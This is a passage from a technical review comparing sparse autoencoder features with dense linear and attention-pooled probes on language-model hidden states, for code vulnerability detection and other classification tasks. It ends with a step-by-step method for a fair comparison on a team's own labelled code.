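They also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering latent's direction into its hidden states. This broke 84% of the correct programs, compared with 19% for a control latent. The direction clearly matters for writing code, but the outputs often shrank to comments or empty strings, which suggests that it helps produce code in general and not correct code specifically. The equivalent latent for incorrect code promoted the digit 8 and variants of the word "eight". Removing it fixed 2.2% of incorrect programs, fewer than the 5.5% for the control. None of these experiments tested the predictor latents, so they don't support the claim that those latents detect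 errors.

Work on attention heads gives another reason to distinguish how well a component predicts a property from how much it influences the model's output. A head is one of several parallel parts of an attention step. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how well a linear probe on each head's output told safe code from vulnerable code. They then switched off each of the top 256 heads and measured the change in the model's preference for the safe version. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between -0.07 and 0.02. For each of five bug types, the most influential head was 64th or lower in the probe ranking.

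### Security signals in raw hidden states

Yan and Yao also trained linear probes on whole layers, without an SAE. They used 4,260 pairs of answers written by the model itself, each pair containing a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same Python prompt. The probes averaged the hidden states over the answer and reached 71% to 87% accuracy at the best layer, depending on the bug type. The labels came from CodeQL, a static analyser that looks for known patterns, so the probes may have learned those patterns rather than security in general. The researchers also sampled up to ten answers per prompt and don't mention keeping answers to the same task together when they split the data.

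In the second study of raw hidden states, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose between them. They then appended each answer in turn and recorded the hidden state. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the states for secure and insecure answers separated clearly along the second principal component. This fits the finding that hidden states can rank two versions of a function, but because the model had both versions in its context, the result doesn't show that a probe could classify either version alone.

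Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reveal the type of flaw in insecure code. They reduced the states to two dimensions with PCA and trained a linear classifier on four types, including unsafe use of `eval()` and memory errors. Its F1 peaked at 0.72 in layer 14, up from 0.41 in layer 1. Some of this performance may come from differences in the kinds of code where these flaws occur.

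The researchers considered SAEs but preferred pairs of secure and insecure code, because someone has to work out what each SAE latent means after training. So neither study can show whether sparse features would improve the readout.

### The direct comparison: what a variable does

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense probes on the same hidden states. The labels describe a variable's role in a program. A "stepper", such as a loop counter, moves through predictable values, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. Static analysis rules assigned eleven roles to variables in 126,926 source files. The test set contained 4,238 pairs, each with one variable that had the role and a similar one that didn't.

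The study covered five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with existing SAEs at four layers. A variable's name often comes before the expression that determines its role, and the models cannot attend to later tokens, so the researchers inserted the name again after the relevant statement and read the hidden state there. They trained linear probes on the raw hidden state, on the SAE's reconstruction of it, and on 64 selected latents, as well as a predictor that used only the best single latent.

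| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 latents | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| Single latent | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

The ranges cover the averages for the five models. The last column comes from a harder test on 1,698 pairs, in which a small edit removed the variable's role and the predictor had to score the original higher than the edited version. A classifier that used only character sequences from the code reached 75%. The raw probe clearly did better than this classifier, but the SAE probe with 64 latents did not.

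The reconstruction probe scores about the same as the probe on 64 latents, so limiting the classifier to 64 latents barely lowers the score. Most of the drop from the raw probe's score occurs earlier, when the SAE fails to reconstruct part of what the raw probe uses. A classifier free to weight every latent separately might recover some of the difference, but Vasson and colleagues didn't test one.

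Even the raw probe, with thresholds chosen on validation data, assigned the role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables that no longer had it. It usually gave a higher score to whichever of two versions fitted the role better, but often both scores were above the threshold.

The study's split doesn't keep each repository entirely in training or test, and the accuracy of its automatic labels varies by role. Both problems affect sparse and dense probes alike, so they are unlikely to explain why the dense probe did better in all five models. Variable roles are much more common than vulnerabilities, so a ready-made SAE should represent them better. The sparse probe's worse result here therefore suggests that it would also trail the dense probe on vulnerability detection.

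Latents from ready-made SAEs carry information about code, most clearly about variable roles. The evidence is weaker for Java bugs, where the best result is based on 36 snippets, and for correctness, where single latents barely beat chance. None of these studies shows that SAE latents work better than the raw hidden states the SAE takes as input. The Java and correctness studies don't compare the latents with a linear probe on those hidden states, although this would have taken almost no extra work, since researchers must already compute the hidden states to run an SAE.

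## Comparisons outside code with stronger baselines

Vasson and colleagues compared sparse probes with a plain linear dense probe on one kind of label. Outside code, researchers have compared sparse and dense probes on more than a hundred tasks, with several kinds of dense classifier, some of which used every token. The dense probes usually did at least as well as the sparse ones. Most results favouring sparse features come from studies that limited the dense probe to the last token's hidden state, or that tested both probes on data unlike the training data.

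### 113 tasks and five dense methods

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They used the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where dense probes did best, and up to 1,024 training examples per task. The dense side had five methods:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
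- PCA followed by logistic regression without a penalty
- nearest neighbours, which labels an example like the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees
- a small neural network

For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best validation AUROC. They built the SAE probes as described earlier, using 16 or 128 latents from published JumpReLU SAEs of three widths.

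Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options improves results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the dense methods alone and then from the dense methods and SAE probes together, and compared the test AUROCs of the two picks. They selected on validation data because a researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test scores, so counting an SAE probe's wins on the test set would not show whether it is useful. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. Adding the SAE probe would then lower the test AUROC of the chosen method by 0.02.

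When SAE probes were among the methods that could be chosen for each task by validation score, they were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The choices for the other 99 tasks stayed the same, so the SAE probes must have had lower test AUROC on average than the dense methods they replaced on those 14.

The test wasn't entirely even, since the dense probes had five methods and their best layer, while the SAE probes had only logistic regression on at most 128 latents. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which helps the SAE probes a little. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs. They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B and found no statistically significant improvement in newer designs, so a different activation rule probably wouldn't change the outcome.

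These results make SAGE's ablation look unusual, because its unsupervised SAE separated the classes on BigVul much better than the linear probe did. That adds to the suspicion that Shan and colleagues' probe was weak. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs trained on general text, while Shan and colleagues trained theirs on hidden states from the task's own functions.

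### Scarce data, rare positives, wrong labels and new inputs

With plenty of clean, balanced data, a dense probe has little need for the restriction that an SAE imposes. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested four harder conditions, in which they expected sparse features to help:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Difference from vulnerability data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | selection test | BigVul and PrimeVul have 16,296 and 9,157 training functions |
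| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, the same in training and test | selection test | balanced training sets, 2% to 6% positives in the test sets |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped at random | logistic regression against one SAE probe | label errors follow a pattern |
| Shifted inputs | translated, altered or harder test texts for eight tasks | logistic regression against one SAE probe | new projects and later dates |

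The selection test wouldn't work with noisy labels or shifted inputs, because the validation data would no longer represent the test data. SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve average performance in any of the first three conditions, although the selection test picked them for up to 40 tasks. On shifted inputs, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

The result for scarce data probably applies to code, since small labelled sets such as SVEN fall within the range tested. The result for class imbalance is less informative because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether sparse features would help a classifier trained on balanced data keep its precision when vulnerable functions are rare.

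The label noise in the experiment is also milder than BigVul's. Random flips are unrelated to the text, so a probe with enough examples can average them out, but BigVul's errors follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic in an earlier research post, signed Subhash and Josh. Across tasks and training-set sizes, SAE probes beat the best dense method 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they beat logistic regression on about 40% of tasks. These win rates ignore how far SAE probes fell behind when they lost, and those gaps were also largest in small training sets. A researcher could benefit from the wins only by predicting where they would occur, and the selection test measures that ability. Kantamneni and Engels later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

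The selection test can't explain why the advantage with noisy labels disappeared, because the post and the paper both compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in that setting. The post used an SAE with a million latents and an L2 penalty, while the paper used one with 16,000 latents and an L1 penalty. The choice of SAE may therefore matter for noisy labels, but neither version isolates its effect.

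One result on real label errors seems to favour sparse features. CoLA is a dataset of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. They also compared three classifiers trained on the original labels. On the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, a single SAE latent matched the vote most often, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression.

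This is weaker evidence than it appears because, with only two possible labels, a classifier agrees with the vote on these sentences whenever it disagrees with the original label. A classifier that predicts the original labels poorly therefore does well here, and a coin flip would score 50%. Across all 1,000 sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. Similarly, a detector that looks robust on BigVul's mislabelled functions could just be a weaker detector, so a fair test must also include correctly labelled functions.

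One of the shifted tasks shows how a sparse feature can fail on new inputs. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", with English texts for training and French ones for testing. One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on the French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Subhash and Josh had traced similar failures to the SAEs' mostly English training text. A latent for unchecked copying in C could fail similarly on a project that copies data through its own functions instead of the standard ones.

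Readable latents can also reveal a shortcut. In distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut with a dense probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. Researchers could examine a vulnerability probe the same way, without training an SAE.

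### An attention-pooled dense probe

All of the probes above use only the last token. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when both kinds of probe took the maximum over all tokens. Max pooling suits SAE latents better than raw coordinates. A high latent value suggests that the latent's concept appeared somewhere in the text, whereas a raw coordinate mixes many things, any of which could produce its highest value. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes worked poorly with max pooling, so the Anthropic comparison may have used a weak baseline.

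They therefore built a dense probe that learns which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, q and v, and gives a text with hidden states h₁, …, hₙ the score

s = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ)

The vector v scores each token, like an ordinary linear probe. The vector q determines the weights aₜ, which add up to 1 and set how much each token's score counts. In the earlier example, with a score of 5 on one token and 0 on 470 others, plain averaging gave about 0.01. If q·h is 8 for that token and 0 for the others, the token gets 86% of the weight and the function's score is 4.3. For CodeLlama-7B, this probe would have only 8,192 learned weights. It isn't strictly linear, because the hidden states also determine aₜ, but it needs no SAE.

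SAE probes that used only the last token beat the dense methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the dense methods could also use attention pooling and each side used whichever of its pooled and last-token probes had the better validation score. Most of the apparent advantage of sparse features had come from access to more tokens. These percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 tasks.

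The warning against max-pooling raw coordinates may not hold for code, because Wiryadi's security probes did best with max pooling or a version of it on short windows. Attention pooling also doesn't guarantee a good vulnerability detector, since Lbath and Amini's dense probe used it and reached only 60% accuracy on PrimeVul pairs. In SAGE's main comparison, though, the probe and the SAE presumably used the same last-token state, so unequal access to tokens can't explain the gap between them.

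### Three studies in which sparse features did better

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers for jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. Using published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models, they summed each latent's activations over all tokens. They set each sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, then fitted a logistic regression on all the latents. The two baselines were word counts weighted by TF-IDF and a linear probe on the last token's hidden state.

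The sparse features usually did better than both baselines. On toxic text, their F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 across training-set sizes, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the hidden-state probe. But the sparse classifier summed features over every token, while the dense probe used only the last token's hidden state. An insult in the middle of a text contributes directly to the sums, but affects the last hidden state only if the model's attention carries that information forward. Without a dense probe pooled over all tokens, we can't separate the effect of the sparse features from that of the extra tokens.

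The method could also lead a classifier to use function length as a shortcut on code. Sums grow with the number of tokens, so with a fixed threshold of 1, a longer function will usually have more latents set to 1. Length already predicts the label in many vulnerability datasets.

Taking the maximum over tokens also worked well in an OpenAI study. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used hidden states from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's maximum over the text, kept the 1,000 latents with the largest gaps between class means and fitted a logistic regression. This generally did better than a dense probe on the last token, except on sentiment when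 training data were scarce. Taking the maximum of raw coordinates made the dense probe worse, and averaging normalised hidden states made it much worse. Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled dense probe.

Sparsity itself seems to have added little. In one check, they took the maximum over tokens of each latent's pre-activation, a linear score with no values set to zero, and got about the same results. The gain therefore seems to come from combining the SAE's directions with that maximum.

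Tillman and Mossing also improved the dense probe without an SAE. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and used the hidden state at the end of the question. The question prompts the model to gather the relevant information at that position. This was generally the best method with few labels, and it matched the SAE probe with many. It also generalized better from English to other languages and from conversations to other texts. In two of the four generalization tests, the SAE probe did worse on the new data than an ordinary last-token probe that had the same score on data like the training set.

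Including the question takes some extra computation for each text, but it would be easy to try on code. Yu and colleagues helped their vulnerability probe in a similar way by placing labelled examples before the function.

Sparse features beat dense probes most clearly at detecting personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that the interpretability company built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm. The filter labels each token in a user's message as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these, so it doesn't pool across tokens. Its classifiers use hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, either directly or through an SAE with 32,768 latents. For privacy reasons, they were trained on artificial messages, but they had to work on real ones.

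On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than any of the dense probes, and its recall dropped much less from artificial to real messages. The dense baselines included an attention probe that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from Kantamneni and colleagues', including a larger difference between training and test data, a narrower SAE and the use of Japanese. The SAE's training data may also have mattered, because it included Japanese text, which made the SAE's latents less likely to fail on a new language than the latent for "living room".

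The type of classifier could be another reason. Goodfire used a random forest on the latents and XGBoost on the raw hidden states, after trying logistic regression too. Both methods build decision trees, which normally split on one input at a time. This works well when a single latent represents something like a phone number, but badly when the same information is spread over thousands of coordinates. The classifier that works best on raw hidden states from familiar data may also not be the best one on new data.

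| Study | Input to the sparse classifier | Dense baseline | Attention-pooled dense probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | sum over all tokens, reduced to 0 or 1 | last token | no |
| Tillman and Mossing | maximum over all tokens | last token, maximum or mean | no |
| Goodfire | each token separately | each token separately | yes, an attention probe |

Unequal access to tokens could explain the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing found, but not the one Goodfire found. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) urge caution in interpreting even the disagreement between Gallifant and Kantamneni. Both teams examined pooling, but they used different models and data and selected latents differently. An experiment would have to hold those fixed to show how much of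 the disagreement comes from the baseline. For a target known in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe and giving every method the same number of labels. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers want to reuse its features for many questions or discover something they didn't think to look for.

Goodfire's result is the most encouraging for sparse features on code, because a vulnerability detector also has to work on projects it has never seen. However, a missing length check may depend on lines far apart, unlike a phone number, which is usually recognisable from a few neighbouring tokens. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and did better when covering half of them was enough.

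### Tests in which the true concepts are known

In a real model, nobody knows the full list of concepts behind a hidden state, so it is hard to tell why a sparse feature fails. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing hidden states from known concepts. It gives each of 16,384 concepts a random direction in 768 dimensions, then adjusts the directions to reduce their overlap. Each hidden state is the sum of the directions of its active concepts, about 34 on average. Some concepts tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general concept is active, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

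They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. To score an SAE, they matched each latent to the concept with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's activity predicted that concept. The best SAE design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the constructed hidden states with labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts, reached 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall.

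The comparison favours the linear probes because they had labels and the SAEs did not. It also tests single SAE latents rather than a probe that combines several. Still, the linear probes' high score shows that they can detect rare concepts precisely even when there are 21 times as many concepts as dimensions. The earlier interference formula predicts this. With 34 active concepts of equal strength, interference has a standard deviation of √(34/768), or about 0.21 of a concept's strength. That gives a d-prime of 4.8 and an AUROC of 0.9996, close to the measured 0.9999. This supports the earlier estimate that interference limits a vulnerability probe only if the vulnerability signal is much weaker than those of other concepts. The benchmark doesn't test that case, because it gives all its frequent concepts similar strengths.

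Barin-Pacela and colleagues also constructed hidden states from known concepts, but their linear probes did much worse. Their test data contain combinations of concepts that never occur in training. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training, a probe for concept 1 can raise its score by also responding to concept 2. It then fails when concept 1 appears with concept 3. A vulnerability probe could make the same mistake if unchecked copying occurred mostly in network code in the training data but in image-processing code in the test data.

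Their proposed alternative is sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem for every hidden state h:

minimise ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The columns of W are the dictionary's directions, and z contains the concept values. The method finds z with FISTA, which starts with every value at zero. FISTA then repeatedly adjusts z to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks all the values towards zero, which removes the small ones. An SAE's encoder instead estimates z in one step, using weights fitted to the combinations of concepts in its training data. When the dictionary is unknown, the method alternates between finding z for each sample and improving W.

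Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. With a learned dictionary, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe when there were many more concepts. SAE features gave no consistent advantage over the hidden state at any size.

These results suggest that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The iterative search barely helped when it had to use the SAEs' directions because many of them were wrong. In a small case with 100 concepts, about 1,000 samples were enough to solve this problem for dictionary learning, but more data did not solve it for SAEs. With 5,000 concepts, even the alternating method learned poor directions.

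*SynthSAEBench* provides independent evidence that a better search doesn't make up for a poor dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It rebuilt the hidden states better than any other design they tested, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. As they packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while the match became worse, because it was using the accidental overlap between directions to reduce its error.

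The two studies reach different conclusions about linear probes because they set them different problems:

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | for example, 100 in 47 |
| Active at once | about 34 | up to 10 |
| Value of an active concept | mostly near 4 to 5 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Question for the probe | is the concept active? | is its value above 0.5? |
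| Combinations in the test data | drawn as in training | absent from training |

The difference in difficulty is large even without new combinations. In the example with 47 dimensions, random directions would give interference with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the probe has to distinguish values only 0.2 apart, such as 0.4 and 0.6. In *SynthSAEBench*, an active concept differs from an inactive one by nearly five times the standard deviation of the interference. A probe can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly in familiar conditions and still fail to measure its strength in unfamiliar ones.

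Vulnerability detection partly resembles both. The label marks whether a flaw is present, as in *SynthSAEBench*, but a detector in use will be applied to new combinations of code. Wiryadi's probes still worked on new projects, so new combinations don't necessarily make a linear probe fail. The probes did much worse on new bug types, which is a different problem because the concept itself may be new.

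Sparse coding has shown only a tiny advantage on real hidden states. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each representation across eight text-classification datasets. For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, mean accuracy was 92.38% with sparse coding and 92.21% with either the raw hidden state or an SAE. The gain of 0.17 points is about as large as the raw probe's variation between training runs. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 95.79% with sparse coding, 95.62% with the raw hidden state and 94.63% with an SAE. One of the eight datasets contains source code, and the raw hidden state did best on it, with 96.83% against 96.71% for sparse coding and 96.33% for the SAE. None of the datasets holds out combinations of concepts, so the comparison doesn't cover the case where sparse coding should help most.

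### Better reconstruction doesn't mean better classification

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would not help much, even if poor dictionaries are the problem. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) took the final hidden states of three small language models, just before the output layer. They rewrote each state along the directions that the output layer uses and trained SAEs on the result. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity level, these SAEs preserved more of the hidden state than SAEs trained on the models' output scores.

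They then chose the one latent that best detected each class, such as a news topic or an emotion, using 600 labelled texts. They did the same with the rewritten coordinates, without any SAE. On 1,200 other texts, the single coordinates had a higher mean AUROC than the single latents in all 18 combinations, by 0.0002 to 0.18. Each SAE had only 1,024 latents and was trained on 2,400 texts, so a larger one might do better. The test also doesn't cover classifiers that combine many latents. But it shows that training an SAE can fail to produce a better detector than an existing coordinate.

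Reconstruction scores can also hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that in the middle layers of many models, a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A faint vulnerability signal could easily be in the variance they missed.

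Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by up to 34%. But with 20 latents selected for each of four text tasks, average classification accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and results on individual tasks changed by between −2.4 and +3.1 points. For a vulnerability detector, fitting the same linear probe on the hidden states and on the SAE's reconstructions, as Vasson and colleagues did for variable roles, is a more direct check than the reconstruction score.

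## Running a fair comparison on your own code data

Published results don't show which method will find more flaws in a particular codebase, so a team with its own labelled functions has to test both. The comparison is easiest to interpret if the team starts with a linear probe and changes one thing at a time until it reaches a task-conditional SAE. A team that only needs a detector can stop as soon as a simple classifier is good enough.

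### Fix the data and the alarm budget first

The right split depends on which code the detector will check. If it will check future code in the same projects, the test functions should be newer than the training functions. If it will check new projects, the test functions should come from projects that are absent from training. Either way, all functions from one commit belong in the same set. Ding and colleagues found commits that fixed the same flaw in the same way in several functions, which a random split had spread across training and test data. The team should also strip spaces and line breaks before looking for duplicates. DiverseVul skipped this step, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training data.

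The test set needs the same share of vulnerable functions as the code the detector will be used on. The training set doesn't need to match that share, but balancing it by discarding safe functions can waste data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on balanced sets and on sets with 1,750 non-spam messages. With one to ten spam examples, the extra non-spam messages raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 9 points for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the gain was only 1.5 points, and recall on a different kind of message fell by 6 points. The ratio of safe to vulnerable functions in the training set is therefore another setting to tune, using the same candidate ratios for every classifier.

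The alarm budget is the number of functions that reviewers have time to read. The main score is the number of vulnerable functions among the top-ranked functions that fit within that budget. The team should commit to this score before seeing any results, because a different score can change which method comes out ahead. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested models on BigVul, StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68% and the much smaller UniXcoder had 65%. But with the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, StarCoder2 missed 69% of vulnerable functions and UniXcoder missed 62%.

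A classifier based on simple code metrics, such as a function's length or number of branches, is worth training before any probe. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), such a classifier reached an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best fine-tuned language model and about 4% for random guessing. A probe can therefore score well above chance and still add nothing useful if it doesn't beat the code metrics classifier.

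### An example with 300 alarms

In this invented example, the test set has 10,000 functions, 200 of them vulnerable, and reviewers can read 300 alarms. The team tries a linear probe and an SAE probe, each at its default threshold and at the threshold that gives exactly 300 alarms.

| Classifier and threshold | Alarms | Vulnerable functions found | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
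|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, default | 1,140 | 160 | 14% | 80% | 85% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SAE probe, default | 120 | 70 | 58% | 35% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Linear probe, 300 alarms | 300 | 110 | 37% | 55% | 77% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SAE probe, 300 alarms | 300 | 104 | 35% | 52% | 75% | 0.42 | 0.41 |

At the default thresholds, the SAE probe has four times the linear probe's precision and a clearly higher F1 and MCC, so a team relying on any of these scores would choose it. Balanced accuracy is just as clearly higher for the linear probe. When the thresholds are set so that each probe raises 300 alarms, the two are nearly equal, with the linear probe finding six more vulnerable functions. All five scores are then higher for the linear probe, because with the number of alarms fixed, they depend only on how many vulnerable functions each probe finds.

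The default thresholds would also waste the reviewers' time. They can read 300 alarms, but the SAE probe raises only 120. The linear probe raises 1,140, and if the reviewers read 300 of those at random, they will find about 42 vulnerable functions. They would find 110 by reading the 300 with the highest scores.

AUROC could also be misleading here because 300 alarms correspond to a false positive rate of about 2%, so only a small part of the ROC curve matters.

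### Tune the linear probe

The team should adjust the linear probe's threshold first and leave everything else unchanged. If the probe then matches the SAE probe, the gap came from the threshold. If a gap remains, the team can use validation data to choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty strength, recording the score after each change.

The next classifier to add is the attention-pooled probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Latent Undertow* (2026) suggests that the choice of tokens can matter more than the complexity of the classifier. It measured how much typos lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate. With localised typos, recall fell by 12.0 points for a linear classifier on a single token's hidden state, 12.5 points for a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small neural network) on the same token, and 0.5 points for an attention-pooled probe over the whole text.

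Using every token doesn't guarantee robustness, though. In the paper's other setting, an MLP that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the attention probe lost 3.8 and the single-token linear classifier lost 6.9. A team can run a similar test on code by renaming variables or rewording comments, since these changes leave any flaw in place.

### Add the parts of the SAE one at a time

The wide MLP has as many hidden units as the SAE has latents and uses the same layer and pooling rule, but it has plain ReLU units and is trained without a reconstruction or sparsity loss. With 65,536 hidden units and perhaps 16,000 training functions, it can easily memorise its training data, so the team needs to tune its weight penalty and stop training when the validation score stops improving. Otherwise, the MLP may perform poorly only because it overfitted.

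Next, the team fits a logistic regression on the unsupervised SAE's latents. To avoid favouring latents with large activations, the team can select them as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, by the mutual information between the label and whether a latent is active. This measures how much knowing whether the latent is active reduces uncertainty about the label. The team then tests the task-conditional SAE, which differs only in adding the classification loss.

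The last classifiers use copies of the SAE with random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. One fixes the decoder at random values and trains the encoder. Another fixes the encoder at random values and trains only the decoder and the thresholds. The fixed encoder is the stricter control for an SAE probe, because the classifier uses only the encoder's output.

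One test used the single best latent to classify texts by topic, sentiment and other properties. With about 225 active latents per token, the fully trained SAE and the one with a random decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The one with a random encoder reached 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50, so three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing did not require learned encoder directions.

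Random directions differ from learned ones in many ways, so a shuffled encoder is a useful additional control. To build it, the team shuffles each hidden-state coordinate's encoder weights across the latents, using a separate shuffle for each coordinate. This keeps each coordinate's set of weights but destroys the learned directions, whereas reordering whole latents would only rename them. The team then resets the thresholds and fits a new classifier, as with random directions.

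The table gives the most likely explanation when a simpler classifier matches a more elaborate one at the same number of alarms.

| Simpler classifier | Classifier it matches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code metrics | Tuned linear probe | The labels follow simple properties such as length |
| Linear probe with only its threshold changed | SAE probe | The gap came from the threshold |
| Linear probe with a new layer or pooling rule | SAE probe | The original probe used a poor choice of hidden states |
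| Attention-pooled probe | SAE probe pooled over all tokens | The SAE probe gained from having more tokens |
| Wide MLP | Task-conditional SAE | A nonlinear classifier was enough, so sparsity wasn't the cause |
| SAE with a random or shuffled encoder | Unsupervised SAE | The gain came from the width and the cutoff, not from learned features |
| Unsupervised SAE | Task-conditional SAE | Training the SAE on the labels added nothing |

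The best evidence for sparse features would be an unsupervised SAE beating the tuned dense probes, the wide MLP and its own random copies. If only the task-conditional SAE beats the dense probes, the comparison that matters is with the wide MLP.

### Measure the uncertainty and repeat the test elsewhere

In the invented example, the linear probe found 110 vulnerable functions and the SAE probe found 104. Suppose both found the same 85, so the linear probe alone found 25 and the SAE probe alone found 19. The standard error of the difference is about √(25 + 19), or 6.6 functions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 fewer to 19 more for the linear probe. This result doesn't show which probe is better. It also doesn't show that they are equal, since the interval includes differences that would matter to the reviewers.

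You would need about 940 vulnerable functions to narrow the interval to ±3 percentage points of recall, if the two classifiers disagreed just as often. PrimeVul's original test set has only 695. AUROC also needs a large sample. Melo and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.644 for CodeLlama-7B, which has a 95% interval of 0.626 to 0.659 even with 1,618 pairs.

This calculation treats functions as independent, but functions from the same project aren't. To account for this, the team can use a bootstrap that draws whole projects at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the test set. The team then picks each classifier's top 3% of functions, records the difference in recall, and repeats the process from the draw onward a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval. Training also varies by chance, so the team should train each SAE and MLP with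 several random seeds.

A second dataset needs labels from a different source. PrimeVul includes data from BigVul, so it is a poor second test after BigVul. A set of flaws that someone has reproduced by running the code, or a dataset that experts labelled by hand, would be more informative.

The team can test the trained classifiers on the new data unchanged, then retrain them on that data and compare them again. If the SAE's advantage disappears in both tests, it was probably an artefact of the first dataset, provided the new dataset is large enough to detect an advantage. If the advantage appears only after retraining, the method may still be useful, but the features it learned don't transfer.

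### Reasons to use sparse features without higher accuracy

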